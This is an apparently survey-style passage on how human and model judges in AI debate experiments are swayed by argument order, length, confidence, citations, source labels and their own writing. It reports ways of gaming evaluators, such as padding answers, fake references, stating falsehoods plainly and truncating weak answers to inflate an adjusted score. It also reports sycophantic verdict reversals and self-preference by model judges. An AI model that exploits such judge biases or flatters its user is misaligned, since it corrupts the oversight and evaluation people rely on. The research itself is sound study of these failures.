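A primacy effect is an advantage for the argument presented first, and a recency effect is an advantage for the one presented last. Miller and Campbell (1959) showed that timing can produce either one. They condensed the record of a trial over damages so that all of one side's material came in one block and all of the other side's in a second. They set the delay between the blocks and the delay between the second block and the verdict each to either zero or one week.

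People favored the side they heard second (recency) when a week separated the two blocks of arguments and they judged right after the second. When the blocks ran together and people judged a week later, they favored the side they heard first (primacy). The other two combinations showed no clear effect. Miller and Campbell explained this by forgetting, which is fast at first and then slows down. If a week separates the blocks, the first has faded by the time people hear the second. If the blocks run together, both have faded by similar amounts a week later, so any lasting advantage of the side heard first can affect the verdict. A judge who reads a short debate and answers at once has neither delay, so this account predicts little effect in either direction.

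Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) studied how people revise a belief as evidence comes in. In a simplified version of their belief-adjustment model, a person's belief *b* and an argument's strength *k* both lie between 0 and 1. An argument in favour raises the belief by (1 − *b*)*k*, and an argument against lowers it by *bk*. For a given *k*, an argument against therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, while an argument in favour raises a weak belief more.

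Suppose a judge's belief in "masters" starts at 0.5, and the judge hears two opposing arguments, each of strength 0.5. If the argument for "masters" comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If that argument comes second, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so in both orders the judge ends up favoring the side heard last.

The model predicts this recency effect when people update their judgement after every argument. When they make a single judgement at the end of a short, simple series, it predicts primacy, because they anchor on the first argument and adjust too little for the later ones. Complex material makes people more likely to update step by step, which favours recency, while in a very long series their attention fades and primacy returns. A judge who reports a confidence level after each round of a debate should therefore favour the last speaker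 more than a judge who reads the whole transcript and answers once. There is little evidence from debates, although the human judges of detective debates in the study by Liu and colleagues did better when the true side spoke first.

### How answer swapping works

The usual remedy for position bias is answer swapping, which takes two readings of the same finished debate:

1. Print the debate with answer 1 as A, in the first position, and record the judge's verdict.
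2. Exchange the labels and the printed order, and give this version to the judge with no memory of the first reading.
3. Translate both verdicts back from letters to answers, and combine them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common rule for combining the verdicts from the two orders, which is to accept an answer if it wins both times and otherwise record a tie. A better method is available when the judge also gives probabilities.

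Let *w* be the weight of the evidence for answer 1 and *s* the advantage of the first slot, both in log-odds. If the two simply add, the log-odds that the judge picks answer 1 are *w* + *s* when that answer comes first and *w* − *s* when it comes second. Averaging the two gives *w*, which removes the effect of the slot. Statisticians were adding order terms to models of paired comparisons by 1977 (*DIAL*, 2026), long before language models were used as judges.

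If the evidence is 0.4 and the slot term is 0.9, the two readings give log-odds of 1.3 and −0.5, so the judge is 79% sure of answer 1 in one order and 38% sure in the other. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.4, or 60%, which is what the evidence supports. Averaging the probabilities gives 58%. Under this model, averaging probabilities always picks the same winner as averaging log-odds but understates the confidence.

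The rule that uses only verdicts does worse here. Answer 1 wins once and loses once, so the result is a tie even though the evidence favours it. The rule produces a winner only if the evidence outweighs the slot term.

In the confident reversals, the judge gave more than 98% probability to opposite answers in the two orders. A probability of 98% corresponds to log-odds of about 3.9, so by the same arithmetic, the slot term must have been larger than 3.9, more than four times the value in the example.

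### What swapping leaves in place

Averaging cancels the slot term only if both answers gain equally from the first slot. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. This pattern doesn't undermine averaging. A fixed slot term of 0.9 will overturn evidence of 0.4 but not evidence of 2, so close pairs flip more often even if the term never changes. If the term does grow in close pairs, it still cancels because both readings use the same pair.

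Averaging the scores from both orders can still favour the wrong answer if one answer gains more from coming first than the other does. An argument with a vivid opening quotation might gain a lot, for example, and a dry rebuttal hardly anything. If *w* is answer 1's lead on the evidence, and answers 1 and 2 gain *s*₁ and *s*₂ from coming first, the average is *w* + (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/2. Suppose the evidence slightly favours answer 2, with *w* = −0.2, while *s*₁ is 0.9 and *s*₂ is 0.1. The score is 0.7 when answer 1 comes first and −0.3 when answer 2 does, so the average is 0.2, which wrongly favours answer 1.

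Swapping the order also can't remove a preference that stays with an answer wherever it appears. After shuffling both labels and positions, Liu, Liu and He still found that GPT-3.5 leaned towards Pro and GPT-4 towards Con. For a similar reason, the experimenter has to swap the letters as well as the order. If "masters" is still answer A after the order is reversed, a preference for the letter A favours it in both readings.

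A judge with strong position bias, or an erratic one, will produce many ties, in which the verdict reverses when the arguments are swapped. Dropping these ties overstates the judge's accuracy because it removes most of the hard cases. Khan and colleagues avoided this by scoring both readings, so that a reversal counts as one right verdict and one wrong one. If a tie is used as a training reward, it gives the debaters no information about which argument was better.

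### When the speeches themselves depend on the order

If the speakers in a debate took turns, the second speaker wrote after seeing the first speech, so swapping the finished speeches would put a reply before the claim it answers.

Two experiments with groups of models show that turn order affects what the speakers do. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one stronger and two weaker models discussed a question in sequence, and the majority decided the answer. When the stronger model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. The discussion had no separate judge, so this is evidence about how speakers affect each other, not about how a judge reaches a verdict.

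*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports results for all six speaking orders of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all three agents sounded more right-wing in the early rounds when the Republican opened, and more left-wing when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the concluding remarks. A judge would still have read different speeches depending on who opened, and rearranging one transcript would not produce the other.

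The simplest way to avoid this is to have both debaters write at the same time, as Khan and colleagues did, so that neither replies first. Both can make a claim in the last round that nobody will answer, but they have the same opportunity to do so. One speech still has to appear above the other on the page, so answer swapping remains necessary. Khan and colleagues kept letters and names out of the debaters' instructions because a speech that said "Debater B is wrong" would make no sense after the swap.

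That precaution fails when the judge takes part. In their interactive debates, the judge could question the debaters, often by name or letter, so the team held each debate twice, with the positions exchanged. Debates in which speakers take turns also need to be held twice, with the speaking order reversed. Averaging the two verdicts cancels a constant advantage of speaking last, just as swapping cancels a constant slot term, but it doesn't cancel an advantage that is larger for one side. If the last word helps a liar more than an honest debater, half of the difference remains. The speeches in the second debate are also new, so the verdicts may differ because a debater found a better quotation the second time.

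Correcting for labels takes much less work than correcting for speaking order. To swap the labels, a researcher only needs the model judge to read the transcript once more, which is at most 900 words in Khan and colleagues' design. Changing the speaking order requires a new debate. With two debaters, three rounds and sixteen drafts of each speech, that adds 96 drafts to the original 96. Correcting for both requires two debates and two readings of each.

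Even swapping the order of the arguments is expensive with human judges, because another judge has to read each swapped pair. Mikhailov and colleagues paid their annotators $25 an hour on average, and each comparison took about 12 minutes. At those rates, a second reading would have cost about $5 a pair, or roughly $11,000 for all 2,205 pairs.

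## Do judges favour the longer argument?

Length is often a fair clue to which side is right, since a debater with more evidence has more to quote and explain. Khan and colleagues found that stronger versions of a given debater model used more and longer verified quotations. Of the 16 human judges who answered their survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations, and nine said longer arguments were easier to judge.

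The preference for longer arguments becomes a length bias when judges vote for an argument because of extra words that add nothing, such as a fourth restatement of the ship's plea.

### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that if people find that compelling messages are usually long and detailed, they may learn to treat length as a sign of strength. This rule takes little effort to apply, while spotting a bad argument often requires careful reading. They cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984) in which people who seemed to be relying on such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

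According to Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people examine arguments closely only when they are both motivated and able to do so. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists the number of arguments, whatever their quality, among the cues that sway people who lack the motivation or ability to do this. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken summarise the finding that argument quality influences people who are highly involved in an issue, but not people who are less involved.

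A paid judge in a debate experiment is presumably motivated. But a judge who can't see the story is less able to assess the arguments, and on this theory might count them instead. This is an inference, because the experiments behind the theory measured whether people agreed with a message, not whether they found the right answer. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong message as one that produces mostly favourable thoughts in people who are told to think about it. By that definition, a fallacy that most readers find convincing would count as strong.

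### The word-count tournament

Khan and colleagues encountered length bias while trying to improve their debaters. One method was critique and refinement, in which a second model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. The rewritten arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, and the team couldn't tell whether the refinement or the added length had persuaded the judge.

Suppose refined arguments of 150 words beat the original 100-word drafts 60% of the time. If the judge would also choose the same drafts padded to 150 words over the originals 60% of the time, length alone could explain the whole gain. A team that picks methods by win rate could then adopt one that only makes arguments longer.

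A tournament tested how much length mattered. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, two models from late 2023, each competed in three versions, which were instructed to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The six players debated 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Every pair of opponents argued both sides, so no player gained from being given easier answers.

The team converted the results to Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. If the ratings are *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first player's expected win rate is

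1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Ratings rose with the number of words, and a 100-point lead in rating corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge preferred long arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

The ratings alone don't quite establish that judges favour length itself. A debater with 300 words has room for more quotations and rebuttals, so some of the advantage may have been deserved. But the tournament does show that a debater could raise its rating just by writing more, which was enough to make the earlier comparisons between methods unreliable.

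### Evidence from newer judges

Mikhailov and colleagues found that newer model judges preferred the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. Ten of the twelve model judges showed this stronger preference. The gap was largest (6.5 percentage points) when judges were asked which answer sounded more natural, and smallest (1.4 points) when they were asked which followed the user's request. These comparisons don't separate the effect of length from that of content.

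Soumik came closer to doing so in April 2026 with his 50 padded pairs. For each judge, the table gives his score, which is positive if the judge favoured the longer answers, and how many more pairs the longer answers won than lost.

| Judge | Score | Lead of the longer answers, in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 12 |
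| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 |

Three of the five judges clearly favoured length. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concision, but only by six pairs, which could easily be chance. (One of the paper's summary claims is that all the judges preferred concise answers, but its own detailed results contradict this.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias in Mikhailov and colleagues' swap test, but it had one of the largest length biases here. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not hold for later models.

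### Long arguments can also be harder to judge

A judge may do worse on long arguments without preferring them. Sanayei and colleagues asked models to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. They divided the arguments from one set of online debates into four groups by length and measured how well the models' rankings agreed with the reference ranking in each group. The table gives the average rank correlation for four models from 2024, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

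| Instructions | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| With three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| With three worked examples that include reasoning | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

With plain instructions, the models did best on the shortest arguments. When they were given examples that spelled out which arguments attacked or supported which others, they did better overall, and the differences between groups nearly disappeared.

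The pattern in the first row is not a length bias in the sense used here, although Sanayei and colleagues call it one. The correlation would fall if the models ranked long arguments too high, too low or more or less at random, and only ranking them too high is a preference for length. Comparing the average place of the long arguments in the reference ranking and the models' ranking would distinguish these cases. If they averaged sixth in the reference ranking and fourth in the models' ranking, the models would be favouring them.

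Khan and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge when they extended debates to as many as six rounds. Its accuracy fell considerably after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. Both debaters had the same word limit in every round, so a preference for the longer side is unlikely to explain the drop. The extra text probably just made the weaker judge less accurate.

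### Word limits

The simplest remedy for length bias is to stop the arguments from differing much in length. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words and rejected any argument with fewer than 70 or more than 150. They asked consultants for 200 words and set the limits at 140 and 300.

The team needed a range because models don't hit a word target exactly. Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than asked, while GPT-4-Turbo was more precise. For each argument, the team generated three candidates and discarded those outside the range. If too few were left, they used some of the rejected ones, shortening any that were too long and marking the cut.

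With the limits in place, writing several drafts and keeping the most persuasive one worked better than critique and refinement, but refinement still produced more persuasive debaters than a single unrevised draft. This suggests that refinement had improved the arguments and not merely lengthened them, although refined arguments still tended to be longer than others within the permitted range of 70 to 150 words. One argument could therefore be more than twice as long as another, and a difference of that size was enough to produce a clear gap between judges and people in Mikhailov and colleagues' data.

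Tight word limits don't seem to have made human judges much less accurate in experiments by Khan and colleagues, even though such limits might leave out evidence. The experiments used two lengths, 80 to 110 words per argument and 300 to 350. In debates that judges read as finished transcripts, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all the experiments with human judges, which also differed in questions and debaters. The long arguments faced other long arguments, so the experiments didn't test length bias.

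Giving both debaters the same length limit isn't necessarily fair. A false claim can take one sentence to make and five to refute, in which case the limit hurts the honest debater more. The limit also doesn't stop a debater from filling the space with repetition.

### Adjusting for length afterwards

When the answers already exist, researchers can estimate the effect of length and subtract it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) for AlpacaEval, a test that compares a chat model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the chat model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the chat model's win rate.

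The original test was easy to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

Their correction is a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a win as a sum of separate influences. If the model under test is number 1 and the baseline is number 0,

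log-odds that model 1 wins = (θ₁ − θ₀) + φ tanh(*d*/*s*) + (ψ₁ − ψ₀)γₓ.

The terms are as follows:

- θ₁ − θ₀ is the general difference in quality between the two models, as the judge sees it.
- *d* is the length of model 1's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, a measure of how much it typically varies.
- φ is the strength of the length effect for this pair of models. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less.
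- γₓ is the difficulty of instruction *x* for the baseline, and ψ₁ − ψ₀ is how differently the two models respond to that difficulty.

Dubois and colleagues fit the regression to the judge's preferences, set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds to a probability and average over all the instructions. The result estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long.

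In an invented example, the quality term for one instruction is −0.3 and the instruction term is +0.1, so the log-odds without length are −0.2. If φ is 0.8 and model 1's answer is longer by one standard deviation, length adds 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. This raises the log-odds to 0.41, which gives model 1 a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, its chance is 45%, so model 1 was ahead only because its answer was longer. If its answer had been longer by two standard deviations, the unadjusted chance would have been 64%, only four points higher, because tanh has begun to level off.

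The adjusted score is much harder to manipulate. With the adjustment, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% without it.

The same regression could be applied to a debate tournament, with debaters in place of models. Correcting the verdict in a single debate would be harder, because φ would have to come from other debates with the same judge.

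### Does the adjustment remove real merit?

The regression doesn't show why longer answers win. Suppose a debater writes more whenever she has found more evidence, and wins those debates because of the evidence. The regression would attribute at least some of those wins to length, and setting the length term to zero would remove credit she had earned for the evidence.

Dubois and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit the same weakness in the opposite direction, by deliberately cutting off a model's answers to the instructions it handles badly. Those answers lose, the regression attributes the losses to their shortness, and the correction raises the model's score. To guard against this, they add a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's quality first and to length only afterwards.

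The paper's best evidence against the objection is a comparison with human preferences. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the adjustment. If the adjustment had mostly removed merit that people care about, the correlation should have fallen.

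This is good but not conclusive evidence that the adjustment helps on average. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may themselves favour length, so agreement with them doesn't show that the bias is gone. A correction can also improve a ranking of models while being unfair to a model whose long answers really are better.

The adjusted win rate also remains somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one small model's adjusted win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the answer length it was told to aim for. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be too short to be useful. The paper argues that the right length is undefined for many requests, and proposes stating a limit in the instruction, much as Khan and colleagues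 did for debaters.

Debates with known answers would allow a more direct test than human preferences do. Researchers could apply the adjustment for length to a judge's verdicts and count how many become right and how many become wrong. Accuracy should rise if length had only been misleading the judge, and fall if the longer arguments had been winning on their evidence.

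## Do confidence, citations and technical language sway judges?

A debater who has run out of evidence can still sound more certain, cite an authority or use technical terms, such as "high-value detainees" for the alien ship's passengers. Researchers don't always separate these tactics. For example, *BiasScope* (2026) defines authority bias to include both citations and phrases such as "studies show".

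### When the signals are evidence

Each signal is sometimes worth listening to.

| Signal | Real evidence when | Empty when |
|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | The speaker is usually right when certain and admits doubt otherwise | The speaker would sound just as sure defending the other answer |
| Borrowed authority | The source exists, supports the claim and comes from someone able to know | The source is invented or concerns something else |
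| Expert-sounding wording | The terms make the claim precise enough to check | Plain words would have said the same thing |

How far a signal should move a judge depends on the ratio

*r* = P(signal | speaker is right) / P(signal | speaker is wrong).

When a speaker says "certainly", the judge should multiply the odds that she is right by *r*, which is how often she says it when she is right divided by how often she says it when she is wrong. If a friend says "certainly" in 60% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong, *r* is 3, and even odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that she is right. A debater who has to defend an assigned answer may say "certainly" 90% of the time whether the answer is right or wrong. Then *r* is 1 and the odds should stay even, but a judge who treats the debater like the friend will still go to 75%.

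### How people use confidence

People seem to keep this habit even when confidence is misleading. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

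A hypothetical case shows why this is a mistake. Both advisers predict that ten stocks will rise, and seven do. The moderate adviser gives each stock a 70% chance of rising, and the extreme adviser gives each 95%. They are right equally often, but the moderate adviser has a better Brier score (0.21 versus 0.27, where lower is better).

The students also thought the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment confidence affected how many correct predictions they believed an adviser had made. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic. Their third experiment also suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly, so the heuristic may not be due to laziness.

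Confidence can backfire once an error comes to light. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that a mistake in testimony damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it. Afterwards, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a more confident one.

This may give debate an advantage over consultancy, because an opponent has a reason to expose the mistake and a lone consultant does not. The model-judge results in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* fit this account. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped sharply when a consultant argued confidently for the wrong side, and was more stable in debates. But the experiment didn't compare confident consultants with hesitant ones, so the drop may have had little to do with tone.

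### How model judges treat certainty and doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) isolates tone more carefully. The team used GPT-4o to make two more versions of each of 2,000 answers to factual questions, one with a phrase of certainty ("I am confident that") and one with a phrase of doubt ("I'm not sure, but"). Human annotators checked the new versions. Five models from 2024 or earlier acted as judges. Each saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and only had to decide whether that version matched the reference, so tone should have made no difference.

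Expressions of doubt made a large difference to some judges. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain form, 90.1% when they included a phrase of certainty and 47.8% when they included a phrase of doubt. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 92.7%, 91.2% and 73.7%. GPT-4-Turbo accepted slightly more of the answers expressing doubt than of the plain ones. Nine human annotators, working on a sample of 100 answers, were about 87% accurate with all three versions.

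Some of the penalty may come from how the judges understood the task. A strict judge could treat one of the phrases, "I cannot provide a definitive answer", as a refusal even when the correct answer follows.

A second experiment is closer to a debate. The judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same instruction, without a reference answer, and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

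| Judge | Both plain | Right answer doubtful, wrong one plain | Right answer doubtful, wrong one certain | Right answer certain, wrong one doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 89.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 88.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 88.8 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 94.8 |

When judges have no reference answer, they can legitimately treat doubt expressed in an answer as evidence. But they could have checked many of these answers themselves (one instruction asks them to convert five seconds to milliseconds), and the stronger judges relied on tone much less.

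The bias comes mostly from judges penalizing doubt rather than rewarding certainty. Every judge did worse when the wrong answer was stated plainly than when it included a phrase of certainty, so emphatic phrases slightly hurt the answers that used them. With these judges, a dishonest debater whose opponent admits doubts would therefore do best to state the falsehood plainly.

When Llama 3 70B compared plain answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. Adding phrases of doubt to GPT-4o's answers reduced this to 22.8%. Training on such verdicts would discourage honesty about uncertainty.

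More recent work finds that assertive wording can also help an answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that making one of the competing answers more assertive shifted outcomes towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline judging procedure. Under two other procedures, the shift ranged from almost nothing to 14 points. An answer that is assertive throughout may read more naturally than one with "very confidently" inserted into it, which could explain why certainty helped here and hurt in the earlier experiment.

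Models that debate each other also respond to confidence. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to give up its answer when the other was more confident. This was risky because neither model's confidence ever fell below 60%. In 577 cases, the first speaker was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer that the discussion then corrected. The judge's own confidence is no more reliable, since the most confident human judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates were right less than half the time.

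### References, labels and endorsements

The best-known test of whether fake references sway human and model judges is *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers added fake references to some answers and rich formatting to others, then collected thousands of evaluations. Both human and model judges were vulnerable, though not equally, and even the strongest models of the time had considerable biases. The researchers then used these biases to attack model judges, which suggests that a debater could exploit them too.

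Their method works without a known correct answer, so it can show that a fake reference changed a verdict, but not whether the new verdict was wrong. In a debate with a known answer, it matters more how often a fake reference makes the false side win.

The presence of a citation may matter more than its source. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fabricated ones or none. Citations of either kind raised the models' rate of hallucination (false or made-up output), while the prestige of the publication made almost no difference. The models weren't choosing between rival arguments, so this is only indirect evidence about judges. More direct evidence comes from the debates about hidden stories, where model judges sometimes gave credit to quotations marked as unverified.

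A label naming a text's source can also sway judges. Sun, Wu and colleagues found in *Label Effects* that both people and model judges trusted the same information more when it was labeled as human-written than when it was labeled as AI-generated. Eye tracking showed that the people relied heavily on the label.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* compares several such cues on the same answers. Its judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, and the team added a favourable or an unfavourable version of each cue. The majority cue, for example, was a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful or that 87% had found it unhelpful. The table shows the average change in Llama 3.1 8B's scores from a starting average of 5.84.

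| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (an academic-style citation in the favourable version) | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Source (a strong or weak model named as author) | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Majority opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Tone (a few scholarly terms in the favourable version) | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Refinement (a claim of careful revision in the favourable version) | +0.78 | −0.57 |

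Adding a citation hardly changed the average score, and the note about a favourable majority lowered it. Scholarly terms raised scores a little, mostly on questions that test knowledge and hardly at all on school mathematics. Unfavourable cues usually had much larger effects. All seven judges in the study showed this asymmetry, although unfavourable cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by only 0.36 points on average, compared with 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B.

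The small effect of citations seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' result. This may be because a citation too weak to raise a score from 5 to 6 could still decide between two nearly equal answers. If the asymmetry carries over to debates, a debater would gain more from discrediting the opponent's argument than from embellishing their own.

### What the cues do inside a model

The same study examined how three open models represent these cues internally. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The team recorded the hidden state at the end of each input, just before the judge gave its score.

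Most answers with an added cue produced hidden states well away from the tight cluster produced by ordinary answers. Different cues moved the hidden state in different directions. For example, the claim of careful revision and a note tying the author to a disliked social group were hard to tell apart at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, but clearly distinct by layer 25. By that layer, three to five directions captured most of the effect of each type of cue. So a judge has no single internal quantity for bias that covers authority, majority opinion and length.

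Being able to read a cue from the hidden state doesn't prove that the cue affects the score through that state. To test this, the team changed the state while the model was judging. If *h* is the hidden state at one layer and *v* is the direction associated with a cue, they replaced *h* with

*h′* = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the size and sign of the change. With a positive α, the model scored an ordinary answer as if the unfavourable cue were present. With a negative α, it scored an answer that did contain the cue almost as if it were absent.

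The effect probably depended on which direction was used. Random changes of equal size moved the scores less than a tenth as much. Using the direction for a different cue had 40 to 50% as large an effect as using the right one. That is still well above random, so the directions partly overlap.

The team ran this test on only three types of unfavourable cue, so the result may not hold for all seven. They estimated the directions from cases where the cue had changed the score by at least two points. They don't claim that the judge normally reaches its biased score in this way.

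The hidden states also helped to predict bad scores. The team tested a simple predictor based on these states on three sets of questions that had not been used to find the directions. Given one case where the score would drop and one where it would stay fair, the predictor ranked the first higher 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a model that read only the text. Detecting whether a cue was present was much easier than predicting whether the score would fall, which suggests that a cue often shows up in a judge's hidden states without lowering the score.

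### Content and form in legal arguments

Short phrases and notes are cruder than a skilled advocate's arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested whole arguments on 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in each case had disagreed with each other, so competent experts could reasonably take either side.

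Four models served as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers then gave 20 model judges the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates. Since every advocate appeared at random on either side, a judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half of the time. For a pair of advocates that win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* trials, the judge's persuadability is

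|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the value is 0.25.

The choice of advocate affected every judge. Across all pairs, the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, the range was 63% to 91%.

A better advocate might make better legal points or present the same points more attractively. To separate these explanations, the researchers sometimes gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If judges are persuaded by the points rather than their presentation, the summary should help weaker advocates catch up. The gap between advocates shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount.

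In a more direct test, an advocate with the summary argued against the same model without it. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, but only one result was statistically significant on its own. Content therefore has some influence, but Suttle and Lillis could not measure how much of the persuasion came from content rather than form.

Human opinion is of limited help in separating style from legal substance. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on 100, barely more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The model judges were apparently responding to something that the graduates didn't value, which could be style, or legal substance that the graduates missed.

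The legal cases also show how hard it is to tell whether a response to authority is a bias. Across all the judges, arguments that opened with a precedent (an earlier court decision) won more often than those that opened with the wording of the law. But a precedent is a legitimate reason to decide a case one way. Suttle and Lillis think the more likely explanation is that strong cases have precedents to cite, rather than that citing one is a winning tactic.

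### When resistance to persuasion is a failure

A judge that lets each advocate win equally often may be following its own view of the case, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. Measured persuadability is equally low in both cases. The researchers distinguished the two cases by reversing the order of the arguments, and by giving the judge only an argument against the verdict it had reached on its own.

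| Judge | Average win rate of the more successful advocate | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after hearing only the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 35% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger thinking budget | 61% | 11% | 7% |

(The last two columns for Gemini come from version 3.1, because Google had withdrawn version 3 by then.)

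A developer who chose the judge with the lowest persuadability in the first column would have picked GPT-5-nano, the worst of the four. It changed its verdict in more than half of the trials when the order was reversed, about as often as if it had chosen at random, and it usually accepted a one-sided argument. Gemini did neither, so its low persuadability more plausibly reflects a view of its own.

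A judge that is stable in one setting may be unstable in another. The 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from trials in which it saw the argument without its earlier verdict. When the conversation included that verdict, followed by a user's argument against it, Claude changed its verdict 55% of the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They expect sycophancy to matter much less when two advocates disagree, because the judge then has no single user's position to adopt.

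## Do model judges favour their own writing?

Model judges may also show self-preference, favouring an argument because they wrote it. If GPT-4 has this bias and judges an alien ship debate in which it argued for "masters" against Claude, "masters" starts with an advantage unrelated to the story.

Many model judges pick their own text more often than other judges would. Researchers disagree about how much of this is bias, because a judge may also pick its own text when that text is better, or when it can't tell which is better.

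### Recognition and preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model was then shown one of its own summaries alongside one by another model or a person. In some trials it had to pick the better summary, and in others the one it had written.

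GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning (further training) on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

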